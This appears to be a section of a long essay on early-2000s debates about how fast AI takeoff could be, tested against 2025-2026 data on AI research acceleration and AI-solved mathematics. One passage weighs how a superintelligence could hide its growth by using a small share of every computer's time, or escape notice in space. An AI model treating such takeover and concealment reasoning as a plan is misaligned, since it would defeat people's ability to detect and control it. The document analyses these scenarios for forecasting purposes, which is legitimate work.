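Two years later, the same disagreement about speed led to a dispute over what governments should do. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison accused the Singularity Institute of ignoring politics. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on five-billion-dollar computers owned by corporations and governments, which would design the AIs to pursue profit or military power. He thought only a strong public movement, backed by a government agency, could make those organisations protect everyone's interests.

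Yudkowsky answered on 10 May that Hibbard had "an extremely different model of AI". He listed six assumptions that he thought Hibbard's politics required. One was that there would be no hard takeoff and no "first" AI, because everyone's systems would improve at roughly the same rate. Yudkowsky was worried about AIs that "go FOOM", and said he might dismiss a dispute over any other kind as ordinary politics. He also thought it hopeless to force Friendliness on programmers who opposed it, since even willing ones would find it hard to get right. Hibbard asked "Where did this come from?" and denied having made the assumption about takeoff.

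On 23 May Goertzel said that the main disagreement was over the speed of takeoff. In the message that Hibbard quoted, Goertzel wrote that a soft takeoff allows many safeguards, such as regulation and careful peer review, that a hard takeoff does not. Much of the institute's advice suited a hard takeoff, while Hibbard's proposals suited a soft one. Goertzel expected a "semi-hard takeoff", which he did not find very reassuring.

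Hibbard then predicted that the first intelligent machines might be decades away and that the singularity would follow years or decades after them. He expected difficult technical problems to remain even then, and he thought intelligence needs experience before it becomes wisdom. People take decades to mature. A superintelligent machine might learn faster, but it might also have more to learn, as higher animals usually take longer to grow up than lower ones. He accepted that regulation would come too late if the change happened before anyone could react. But he was sure people would react if they had time, because films and novels had prepared them to be frightened.

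The argument about experience is sound for skills that an AI can learn only by dealing with people, but less convincing for mathematics or programming, which a machine can practise on its own. Hibbard's forecast therefore fits slow social change better than slow improvement in AI design.

Yudkowsky challenged advocates of regulation to name one specific, enforceable rule that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity, and said that none had yet succeeded. On 29 May, Hibbard proposed requiring any machine that learns and can perform at least *N* operations a second to have human happiness as its only initial "reinforcement value", the thing it learns to bring about. He guessed that *N* should be about 10^15. To enforce the rule, governments could require chips that stop working in large clusters without an inspection certificate, and inspectors could join the design teams. He presented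 the proposal as a first attempt that professionals would have to refine.

Hibbard's limit was 25 times the speed of the large computer he gave as an example of where machine intelligence would probably appear, and a tenth of Bradbury's figure for one brain. A single advanced AI chip now performs about 10^15 operations a second. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also uses computing power to identify models that need extra scrutiny, but it counts the total operations used in training and sets the threshold at 10^25. A machine running at Hibbard's limit would take more than 300 years to perform that many.

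Hibbard also saw that his limit could fail because Goertzel's Novamente might reach human-level intelligence with only 10^11 operations a second, ten thousand times below it. A hardware limit covers only dangerous AIs that need a lot of hardware. It would not cover the kind Yudkowsky feared, which could advance rapidly through better software on a modest computer.

### Gravity, heat and hiding

In May 2002, in an Extropians thread about the Earth after a Singularity, Bradbury and Leitl argued about limits that would apply to any AI. Bradbury argued that AIs, however smart, would need time and energy to lift material out of the gravity of planets and move it around the solar system. A planet converted into computers would have to get rid of its heat. He expected at least a thousand years of gradual adaptation, so he found a hard takeoff "rather questionable" in the physical realm.

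Leitl agreed that physics limits the rate of growth but thought exponential growth would still be very fast by ordinary standards. In his view, machines that started with asteroids and other small, easily reached bodies would not need many years to dim the Sun.

The two forecasts differ mainly in doubling time. Machines with a starting mass of one kilogram would have to double 78 times to reach the mass of Mercury. That would take 18 months at one doubling a week, or 78 years at one a year. Bradbury's figure of a thousand years implies a doubling time of about 13 years.

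Energy determines which of these is realistic. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes about 1.8 × 10^30 joules. The sunlight that falls on the planet would take more than 300,000 years to supply that energy, while the Sun's whole output would supply it in about 80 minutes. So the machines must turn their first material into solar collectors, use the energy they collect to lift more material, and repeat. Gravity slows the start of this process but does not make it take a thousand years.

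A century's progress in a week would require far less than dismantling planets. Lee Corbin asked why a superintelligence couldn't transform just the surface of the Earth within days or weeks. Leitl thought the surface and the top few metres of soil held enough fuel to do it in a few days. Bradbury objected that the AI would first have to design the machines. Citing Drexler, he wrote that there are about 10^148 ways to arrange atoms in a cubic nanometre, and that no AI could explore more than a tiny fraction of them in that time.

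Leitl replied that a design "doesn't have to be optimal to be very useful", and that the constraints on the problem almost determine the solution. Protein design has since shown that he was right about searching. A chain of 100 amino acids has about 10^130 possible sequences, and programs find useful ones after trying only a tiny fraction of them. But Leitl also thought that people could build such computing material with existing technology after about a decade of research and development. He did not say how much of that decade an AI could skip, a question that Yudkowsky's protein route had left open a year earlier.

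Heat would be harder to get round. Bradbury (2002) argued that a superintelligence has to be compact, because signals cannot travel faster than light, and that a compact one uses a lot of power and gives off a lot of heat. He cited work on self-copying machines that consume living matter, according to which they could not spread rapidly without being noticed if detectors were in place. Rough figures support him. The world's plants and soils hold about 2,000 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning it all in three days would release about twice as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun in that time. An AI could hide by using 1% of the time of every computer on the planet, as Bradbury suggested, but it would then have to grow slowly or stay small. People might notice an AI and still fail to stop it, since a three-day takeoff would leave them very little time to respond.

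Bradbury thought space was less well protected. He calculated that a one-kilometre asteroid could hold the equivalent of 4.2 × 10^20 human brains, before allowing for power and cooling. His figure for the volume is that of a sphere with a radius of one kilometre. Near the Earth, a body that size receives about four billion watts of sunlight, enough to run only about 200 million brains at the 20 watts a human brain uses. To run more, the AI would need more efficient computers or collectors much larger than the asteroid.

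Leitl thought a fast takeoff was physically possible and wanted to prevent it. On 14 May he wrote that a more abrupt change "multiplies the risks", and he did not see how Yudkowsky's project could succeed. He hoped instead to "dull the edge", slowing the change so that more people could make it through. He did not explain how, but he thought that beyond a certain point the most advanced minds would stop exchanging information with everyone else, because they would run at a different speed and have nothing to gain, so whatever slowed the change would have to work before then.

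## Charges of wishful thinking and professional bias

Nobody on the lists could calculate how long a takeoff would last, so every forecast was a guess, and people began to argue about why others guessed as they did. Critics of the fast scenario thought it expressed an old religious hope, while its defenders suspected that the critics wanted the world to stay familiar.

### The Rapture comparison

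In December 1996, nearly two years before Hanson's discussion of Vinge, Sandberg told the Extropians that he hated "this silly meme" and saw too much "singularity-worship" on the list. He thought there was no more support for the inevitability of the Singularity than for the inevitability of the dictatorship of the proletariat, and he asked for a well-researched paper. Forste (1996) agreed in *Singularity-worship* and wrote of "the Rapture, er, I mean, Singularity". Some Protestants believe that Christ will take believers up from the Earth at the Rapture.

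David Brin, a science-fiction writer and one of the thirteen commentators of 1998, saw the singularity as the latest of many hopes for transcendence. People had long sought a higher state through prayer and moral discipline, and "techno-transcendentalism" now promised one through knowledge and skill. His earlier examples included Marxism, eugenics, nuclear power too cheap to meter and the space colonies of the 1970s. This list is one-sided, because it leaves out old dreams that technology fulfilled, such as flight. Yet Brin himself thought a singularity highly likely, because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". He argued that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so quickly that only a rapid growth in wisdom could save civilisation. This argument is itself wishful thinking, because the need for such growth does not make it likely.

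More also saw "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes" in the Singularity. He concluded only that such an attractive idea needed critical examination, which is a sensible use of the comparison, and then turned to his objections about experiments and institutions.

Believers had encouraged the comparison with religion. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Yudkowsky called the final stage "the Techno-Rapture or Final Dawn", said it might take a fraction of a second, and said his first allegiance was to the Singularity rather than to humanity. The business magazine Red Herring (1999) reported that Extropians joked about "the technorapture". However, Yudkowsky's *The Singularitarian Principles* accepted supporters who preferred the Singularity to the alternatives but saw nothing to "sing hosannas about".

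Sandberg worried about how the idea affected people's thinking. He said it "fits in too well with our memetic receptors", meaning that people raised on stories of the end of the world accept it easily. He was most afraid of the version he called the Transcension, in which people become something unknowable, because believers could use it to end a discussion, as Christians do with "It is the Will of God". Hanson repeated the warning and asked Vinge to rebuke fans who scolded others for trying to analyse the future.

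Another commentator thought the mathematical word "singularity" led people with apocalyptic tendencies to expect a "square wave", a sudden jump from one level to another, rather than the S-shaped curve the commentator considered more realistic. One of the new names the commentator suggested, "the transcension", would probably have had a similar religious appeal.

### Replies to the comparison

Yudkowsky answered the charge of worship in 1996. He wrote that his views came from dealing with minds quicker and slower than his own, "and not from the tradition of the Apocalypse". He had once spent days on a program that kept crashing while his abilities were at a low. When his abilities recovered, he removed the bugs, simplified the program and doubled its speed in about fifteen minutes. He asked readers to imagine that difference magnified a few hundred times.

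This argument does bear on speed, but it is weak, because the second time he started with a program he had already written, and debugging doesn't require a laboratory. In the same message he told his critics that every argument against the Singularity came from a "merely human mind", but so did every argument for it.

In January 2002 Yudkowsky had a similar exchange with James Hughes, who had written an essay on the politics of transhumanism, the movement to radically improve human beings through technology. Hughes traced belief in the Singularity to a "transcultural millenarian impulse", the longing for a sudden perfect age, and called the Singularity a techno-Rapture for alienated and relatively powerless enthusiasts. He told Yudkowsky that this was a sociological observation and that he felt the longing himself. Yudkowsky replied that the essay treated the belief as false and harmful and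 then explained it "solely through reference to impulses and emotions". His objection was fair, since the passages he quoted do not discuss any technical reason for the belief.

Hughes also distinguished believers who wait for the elect to be taken up to heaven from believers who work to build the kingdom on Earth, and put Yudkowsky in the second group. List members had already disagreed about which attitude the prospect of a sudden Singularity would encourage. In 1996 Peter McCluskey found the idea highly motivating, because a more sudden change makes it easier to imagine one person determining whether the future is friendly or hostile. Sandberg guessed that 95% of people would find so much responsibility frightening and become passive, but neither he nor McCluskey had any data. McCluskey had, however, identified a motive for believing in a fast takeoff, since a takeoff within days could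 make a tiny project the most important in history. People at the Singularity Institute, which was a tiny project, could have had that motive, but this would not make them wrong.

In his 2002 dialogue with Kurzweil, More was still worried about passivity. He described "Passive Singularitarians" who expected others to bring them salvation, and he knew advocates of very long lives who apparently neither exercised nor ate well because they trusted medicine to cure ageing in time. Kurzweil shared his dislike of passivity but suggested that people might long for salvation "precisely to anticipate the Singularity". More asked who could have given them the longing for that purpose, since evolution cannot prepare a species for an event that has never happened. According to *Ray Kurzweil* (2008), an account of an interview at that year's Singularity Summit, Kurzweil said that the idea "did not start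 from religion" and credited more than thirty years of research on technology trends.

### The trend that is about to peak

Chislenko offered an explanation unrelated to religion. He thought people paid most attention to whichever quantity was about to peak, because it was the most exciting trend of the day. They had extrapolated population, then energy use, then expansion into space, and had now turned to computer memory and speed. Each time, all of history looked like preparation for that one explosion. He remembered working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years. At that rate, a child one metre tall would reach five metres in less than twelve years.

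This kind of bias would produce a predictable error. A logistic (S-shaped) curve is steepest at half its final height, so anyone who picks a trend at its steepest has picked one with a single doubling left. Computing has only partly fitted this pattern. Processor clock speeds have risen little since about 2005, but the fastest supercomputers now do over a million times as many calculations a second as those of 1998, mostly because they use far more processors at once. Chislenko gave a good reason to ask what keeps a trend going, but no one could have used it to predict when the growth in computing would stop.

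### A comfortable pace

Yudkowsky made the opposite accusation. On 17 September 1998 he called a slow, understandable transition a "wonderfully pleasant vision" that was both impossible and unimaginative. He claimed that arguments against the Singularity usually assumed, among other things, that change in the twentieth century was already as fast as it could get. The next day he imagined a critic who accepted enormous change but expected it "at a speed I'm comfortable with". He also applied the phrase "wishful thinking" to people who expected to still enjoy chocolate once they were superintelligent.

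The charge of wishful thinking does not fit More or Vinge, because neither forecast what he hoped for. More looked forward to becoming a superintelligence, and he told Kurzweil that he strongly hoped his own, slower forecast was wrong, because faster progress would end ageing and death sooner. He would be in his eighties or nineties by the date he thought most likely. Vinge expected a fast transition but hoped for a slow one.

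The charge of anthropomorphism has more substance. Someone who expects an AI to reach human ability and then stay there for fifty years may be treating the human mind as a natural stopping point. When Yudkowsky answered More in 1998, he supported the charge with an argument about how genes wire the brain. When he answered Samantha Atkins in May 2001, he offered little more than the label, and Atkins complained that he used the word "pretty often" and that the idea deserved more consideration. The charge also doesn't apply to a forecast of slow but steady improvement, which involves no pause at the human level.

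In October 2001 someone wondered whether young people expected an earlier Singularity because they expected faster change than people who had been adults for decades. Clemmensen replied that he was in his fifties and expected it sooner than Yudkowsky did, though one exception does not refute a correlation. Leitl joked that anyone who chose 2040 or 2050 could escape embarrassment in an old people's home or a cryonics flask. Yudkowsky thought that some people did plan for 2040 because they could not bear to look foolish. He put nine-tenths of the probability between 2005 and 2020, and would extend the range to 2025 if there were no organised effort. He called a Singularity in 2050 "absurd", though he accepted that he could be wrong.

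Both of his limits passed without a Singularity. Some of the people who named later dates may well have been afraid of embarrassment, but their dates have not been proved wrong.

### Computer scientists and economists

Max More thought the idea of a superintelligence transforming the world overnight "comes more easily to a computer scientist than to an economist". Yudkowsky had noticed the same division but drew the opposite conclusion. He could not think offhand of a major technologist in the field who had heard of the strong version of the Singularity and preferred the soft one. He named Moravec and Drexler as allies and said the valid reasons were accessible "only through technical knowledge".

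This appeal to experts has two weaknesses. People who expect the most from a technology are the most likely to spend their careers on it, so their agreement partly reflects who joins the field. Outsiders also had few public arguments to check. A day earlier, Hanson had complained that Drexler held dramatic opinions about the pace of change in private but had never, to Hanson's knowledge, defended them in public.

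People's professions did not determine their conclusions. Goertzel built AI systems and expected the takeoff to last years, and Rogers attacked the fast scenario on technical grounds. Hanson had worked on AI at Lockheed and NASA before he became an economist, and he based his forecast of an economy doubling every two weeks on economic history. Training had more influence on which obstacles people thought of than on what they concluded.

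Yudkowsky made fun of professional bias on 18 September in a parody of the King James Bible. In the parody, the Singularity appears to each man in the language of his profession, and he understands it "as if he himself had invented it". Vinge, a mathematician, sees models breaking down. Drexler sees complete control of matter. Hanson finds that it breaks the laws of economics and must proceed at a "rapid but knowable pace". Science-fiction authors, who have watched bad funding ruin the space programme, predict that poor infrastructure will hold back the superintelligent. People who study memes see another apocalypse. Yudkowsky included himself as a "cognitive engineer" who exalts the Singularity because he loves intelligence. Many of the debaters have an amateur's knowledge of the other fields, but each trusts his own field most, and at the end "they are still debating".

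He did much the same thing seriously that day, when he took Drexler's word on nanotechnology and offered to reassure Drexler about programming in return. He wrote that the technical experts seemed to think their own discipline would "not fail in its task". But a transformation within days requires every discipline to succeed quickly. If three specialists are each 80% sure their own field will cause no delay, and the risks are independent, the chance of no delay is 51%.

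### How much a motive proves

If someone would predict a fast takeoff whatever the evidence, their prediction is no reason to expect either a fast takeoff or a slow one. This bias matters most when a forecast rests on intuition. Yudkowsky's "couple of weeks" and More's "years or decades or even centuries" were both intuitions, so doubts about motive should widen the range for both. Such doubts do not affect a calculation that other people can check, such as the sum of a series.

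Resemblance to religion is weak evidence against a forecast for another reason. People have imagined for thousands of years what they would do with unlimited power, and most versions include an end to disease and death. A technology that gave them such power would therefore look a lot like what religions have promised. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of false forecasts of this kind resemble a religion and 60% of true ones do. Someone who began at even odds should then lower the probability that the forecast is true to 40%. The shift stays modest unless true forecasts rarely resemble a religion.

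Political motives raise the same problem. In *Using Technology to Deepen Democracy* (2007), an exchange on a political blog, one participant agreed with a critic that dogmatic libertarians were common among transhumanists. But the participant did not share their ideology and was "relatively uninterested" in criticism of AI forecasts that was really aimed at libertarianism.

### "Singurapture" and "denial"

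Suspicions about motive also affected what the Extropians could discuss. In April 2001, in a thread called "Singurapture", Sandberg asked for more discussion of present problems, without the conclusion "The singularity will make it irrelevant". A member using the name Zero Powers replied that, for most people on the list, the word summed up their hope for the future. He thought the best hope against poverty, religious hatred and incurable disease was a "good dose of super-intelligent friendly AI".

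Sandberg answered that people could already make progress on most of these problems, for example by removing customs duties or spreading education over the Internet. He also thought it was not obvious that a superintelligence would help. If it declared the war on drugs a mistake, politicians might decide the machine was wrong and pass laws against it. This objection also concerns speed, because an AI that has to persuade people must wait for them to change their minds. Sandberg expected escalating exponential growth, "business as usual" but grander every day, which might look like a Singularity from outside.

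John Marlow told a joke in which an AI called HAL announces its solution to AIDS and war in the Middle East: "ELIMINATE CARBON-BASED BIPEDS." Yudkowsky called this "a subgoal stomping on a supergoal", meaning that the AI's solution defeated the purpose of its task, and referred readers to the institute's documents. Sandberg got some of the discussion he wanted when an offshoot of the thread turned to cyber-attacks and Taiwan.

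Two weeks later François-René Rideau told another member that his predictions sounded like those of sectarians who cry "Repent, for the End of the World is near". Curt Adams then wrote that the list had several sceptics about an "immanent" Singularity. Rideau supposed Adams meant "imminent" but liked the slip, because he thought something like a Singularity was immanent in human progress and would come sooner or later.

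By December, Yudkowsky was referring to people "in denial" of the hard takeoff. The phrase implies that disagreement is a psychological symptom, so any counterargument can look like more denial. Jones (2001), in *how shall the singularity take off?*, wrote that the phrase had been on his mind for over a week, and asked for alternative models, with equations if possible. He suggested that an equation for growth might contain a term that had always been zero at the rates seen so far and would matter only when growth became much faster. He also imagined a misguided AI that tried to halt or reverse progress, as some humans did, and thought the result might be a soft takeoff or a series of failed "Spikelets" before the real Spike.

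The growth equation can show what such a term would do. With *p* = 2 and *k* = 0.25, a machine becomes a thousand times more capable in just under four years. Now subtract a resistance that rises with the cube of capability:

d*I*/d*t* = *kI*² − *cI*³

If *c* is 0.000025, the resistance starts at one ten-thousandth of the growth term, too small to notice in early data. It eventually stops growth at 10,000 times the starting level, but delays the first thousandfold gain by only about a day. Hidden resistance of this kind would limit how far a hard takeoff could go without making it soft. For the soft takeoff Jones had in mind, the resistance would have to be strong much earlier, and for his Spikelets it would have to outweigh growth for a time and then weaken.

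## The claims compared with observed AI progress

Several forecasts from the debate named a year, and by December 2026 some of those years had passed.

| Forecast | Made in | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine before 2000, more probably than not | 1965 | Wrong |
| Clemmensen: the Singularity within a decade | 1996 | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky: nine-tenths of the probability between 2005 and 2020 | 2001 | No Singularity by 2020 |
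| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | 1993 | Four years left |
| Bostrom: superintelligence in the first third of the century | 1998 | About seven years left |
| Kurzweil: a machine passes the Turing test in 2029, the Singularity about 2045 | 2002 | Open |
| More: a posthuman Singularity between 2020 and 2100 | 2002 | Open |

Kurzweil's date for the Turing test no longer looks rash. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, found that judges mistook OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time in five-minute text conversations, though Kurzweil had a much longer test in mind.

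These dates concern when superhuman AI arrives, not how fast it improves afterwards. Two other claims were about how AI would get there. Chislenko thought that a million times more memory and speed would produce only "a lot of very fast insects". The fastest computers have since improved by more than that, and AI has advanced further than he expected from hardware alone because researchers also changed their methods. He was right that hardware needs better designs, but the designs that worked can learn, so extra hardware now adds ability without anyone programming each new skill.

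Vinge said the Singularity was probably on its way if programmers gave up step-by-step engineering for unpredictable, biological methods. AI developers have largely done this, though later than the ten or fifteen years he had in mind. They train neural networks instead of programming the networks' behaviour, and often cannot predict what a larger network will be able to do.

### Yudkowsky's five years

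In September 1998, Yudkowsky forecast that a Manhattan Project with a brain-equivalent computer would produce a superhuman AI scientist within five years, and that a Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. He allowed ten years with much weaker hardware, for which he thought a substantial part of the 1998 Internet would be enough. He believed that no other field needed to advance and that humanity had "passed the point of no return in 1996".

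The world met the hardware condition long ago by any estimate used at the time. Bostrom's 1998 paper gave a low figure, from Moravec's method, and a high one, from a count of the brain's connections. Bradbury's figure lies between them. The last column of the table assumes a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second. The company xAI reached that cluster size in 2024.

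| Estimate of one brain (operations a second) | Fastest supercomputer passed it in | Brains in the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec) | 2005 | 1,000,000 |
| 10^16 (Bradbury) | 2011 | 10,000 |
| 10^17 (Bostrom's high figure) | 2018 | 1,000 |

AI chips use less precise arithmetic than the supercomputer rankings measure, so the last column somewhat overstates the cluster's computing power, but not by a factor of a thousand.

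Investment in AI later exceeded the cost of the Manhattan Project, which was about two billion dollars at the time, or over 30 billion in today's money. In 2025 the combined capital investments of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were about ten times that inflation-adjusted cost, with much of the money going to data centres for AI. OpenAI raised 40 billion dollars in a single round that year.

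If the forecast's five years began in 2018, when computers could reach even the high estimate of the brain's computing power, they ended in 2023 without a superhuman scientist. If they began in 2025, when a single AI company could raise a Manhattan Project's budget, they run until 2030. Strictly, the forecast was never tested, because Yudkowsky never had such a budget and nobody built his design.

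But his condition required too little hardware for the method that eventually worked. At Bradbury's figure for the brain's computing speed, a computer equal to one brain would need more than 30 years to perform 10^25 operations, the training threshold above which the European Union gives AI models extra scrutiny. Developers had trained dozens of models beyond that threshold by 2025. Companies with thousands of times the computing power of one brain still took years to develop the AI of the 2020s, though someone may yet find a method that needs far less.

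The Manhattan Project is also an awkward model for an argument that assumes only thinking takes time. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, remarks that the physicists at Los Alamos would not have built the bomb in half the time if they had thought twice as fast. The budget supports this, since Los Alamos accounted for about 4% of the project's cost, while more than 80% went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced uranium and plutonium.

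### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests how capable and how dangerous AI systems are, measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. It has skilled people do a set of mostly software tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI models. For each model it then fits a curve such as

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *P* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, and *b* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The fitted value *h* is the model's *time horizon*, the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. Task length means how long a person takes, and the model itself may need only minutes.

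In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the people METR had tested.

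Whether this is an acceleration depends on the starting date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of about seven months for the period since 2019, a little over four months for models since 2023, and three months for models since 2024. The pace has roughly doubled relative to the average since 2019, but it has not increased relative to the pace for models since 2024.

If the doubling of the pace is real and comes entirely from feedback, the exponent *p* in the growth equation is about 1.2, because the growth rate doubled while the horizon rose 27-fold. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 13% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches infinity after about 28 months. Doublings would take at least a week until the horizon had doubled twenty times, to 28 million hours of human work. People would therefore have about two years of warning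 even on a curve that reaches infinity. A takeoff within days of today's AI would require a jump that does not appear in these data.

The data on long tasks have serious weaknesses. In January METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included such uncertainties in the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

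Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem with the scale. Two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Therefore, only the rough size of an exponent calculated from horizons, such as the 1.2 above, is meaningful.

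The figures are noisy from month to month. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. Within weeks a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66). Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast was much too conservative. In November METR reported 27 hours, which is close to her original guess but comes from different tasks.

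A larger question is how closely the tasks resemble real research. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found speed-ups mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and so train the model automatically. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style estimates of the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

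Naam's comparison should lower estimates of what AI can do in an office today. It matters less for estimates of the pace of progress, because at a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is a delay of about 18 months. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied, and the gap will widen if that continues.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

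Longer horizons do not show that AI is improving AI, because companies have also been buying more chips and hiring more people. To separate these causes, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reading internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest anyone has come to measuring the feedback loop that people argued about on the mailing lists.

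METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it.

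Outsiders cannot check that guess because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it said the material could speed up other developers.

People also disagreed about the shape of the curve. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) allowed that the public models alone could fit a single jump at the release of a model called Mythos, with the same pace before and after, but the unreleased models do not fit that pattern. In a forum comment in *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) suggested that there was a substantial jump at Mythos and that progress then continued at 1.63 times the old rate. A single jump followed by the old pace would be Hanson's one-time gain in productivity, whereas a feedback loop should produce a lasting change of pace.

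The figure of two hides a much larger change in how fast researchers work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from it:

1. AI progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms, and faster research helps only with the algorithms. If compute provides between a third and a half of normal progress, algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
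2. Better algorithms require both research work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute stays the same, output rises only with the square root of the work. Researchers must therefore get through 4 to 9 times as much.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is tenfold.

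Cotra compares this to researchers who live through ten days for every day that passes outside. Yudkowsky imagined very nearly the same situation in 1996, and in his series it would have made progress ten times as fast. By Cotra's figures, it has made progress only twice as fast, mainly because the faster researchers still share the same computers.

If that relation held, each further tenfold increase in researchers' speed would double the pace of progress again. Researchers working a thousand times as fast as people would make progress at eight times the normal pace. A century of progress in a week requires 5,200 times the normal pace, so researchers would have to work about two trillion times as fast as people. But the relation might not stay constant, because an AI with better judgement would choose better experiments and need fewer of them. This is Vinge's distinction between a mind that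 is only faster and one that thinks better.

Cotra derived the tenfold figure from assumptions, so it is not an independent measurement. It is close to the roughly twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's employees informally reported, but people judge their own speed badly. In early 2025 METR timed 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks, allowing AI tools on a random selection of the tasks. The programmers took 19% longer with the tools, but afterwards believed that the tools had made them 20% faster. AI has improved a lot since then, but nothing suggests that people have become better at judging how much it speeds them up.

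The group behind the forecasting scenario *AI 2027* took the Anthropic findings very seriously. If AI caused 80% of a 90% increase, progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Less than three months earlier, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues had published forecasts in which even the most aggressive model put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4% (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They now expect AI that can replace a company's entire research staff to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. Cotra adds that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. These are forecasts of a takeoff over months or a year or two, which is far faster than More expected and far slower than Yudkowsky's "couple of weeks".

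### Thirty-two famous problems

Mathematics is the fairest test of what fast thinking can do by itself, because a mathematician needs no laboratory, courier or factory, and a computer can check a formal proof at once. In the formula for a century's work, the share *s* of mathematical work that cannot be sped up is therefore close to zero. If AI could not speed up mathematics, the case for rapid progress in other fields would be very weak.

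AI has sped up mathematics. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The best single year in that period had four. The recent rate is at least 70 times the earlier average and 16 times the rate in the best earlier year. At 70 times the old rate, a century's worth of such results would take 17 months.

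In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the papers fully solve 63% of the problems and settle special cases of another 27%. An average result took about three hours of the computing available to an ordinary subscriber and cost very roughly 100 to 1,000 dollars. Only about a fifth were counterexamples, so AI was doing more than searching for exceptions to other people's conjectures.

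Even the most famous result followed a partial one. The Riemann hypothesis of 1859 says that certain zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers all lie on one line in the middle of a strip. Until October, nobody had been able to rule out zeros from any part of the strip except a thin, narrowing sliver at the edges. Then one of OpenAI's papers excluded them from a quarter of the strip. About six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis with internal Claude models. Progress still came in steps, but the time between them had shrunk from generations to weeks.

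A count of solved problems leaves out a good deal:

- It omits the failures. OpenAI's model obtained results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%.
- Fame is not difficulty. A problem can be famous because it is easy to state, and AI may have solved the easier ones first.
- A fixed list runs out. At 64 solutions a year, 100 problems last less than 19 months, after which the rate must fall to zero even if mathematicians have found better problems to work on.
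- It gives no credit for asking a good question or building a theory, which is much of what mathematicians do.
- It does not measure use. Leech and colleagues rate the practical value of the result on the strip as "none".

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson likewise wrote in *The Mathocalypse* on 9 October that he knew of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's results (Aaronson, 2026). He did not dismiss them for that reason, and he had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find uses for some of them. But people need a long time to understand 372 papers, unless they leave that to AI as well. Finney's "social shear", in which ideas leave the laboratory faster than society can absorb them, describes the situation well.

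### Patients and world output

Medicine is at the other extreme, because designing a drug faster doesn't make it work faster in patients. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target for a lung disease and to design a drug, rentosertib, that acts on it. That took about 18 months. The company first gave the drug to people in late 2021 and published the results of a 12-week trial with 71 patients in June 2025. Larger trials were still needed. If a drug takes ten years to develop, including 18 months of design, instant design would save 15% of the time.

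AI could also shorten the trials by predicting which drugs will fail or which patients will benefit. Computers have already replaced decades of laboratory work on the shapes of proteins, but nobody has yet shown that they can replace the patients in a trial.

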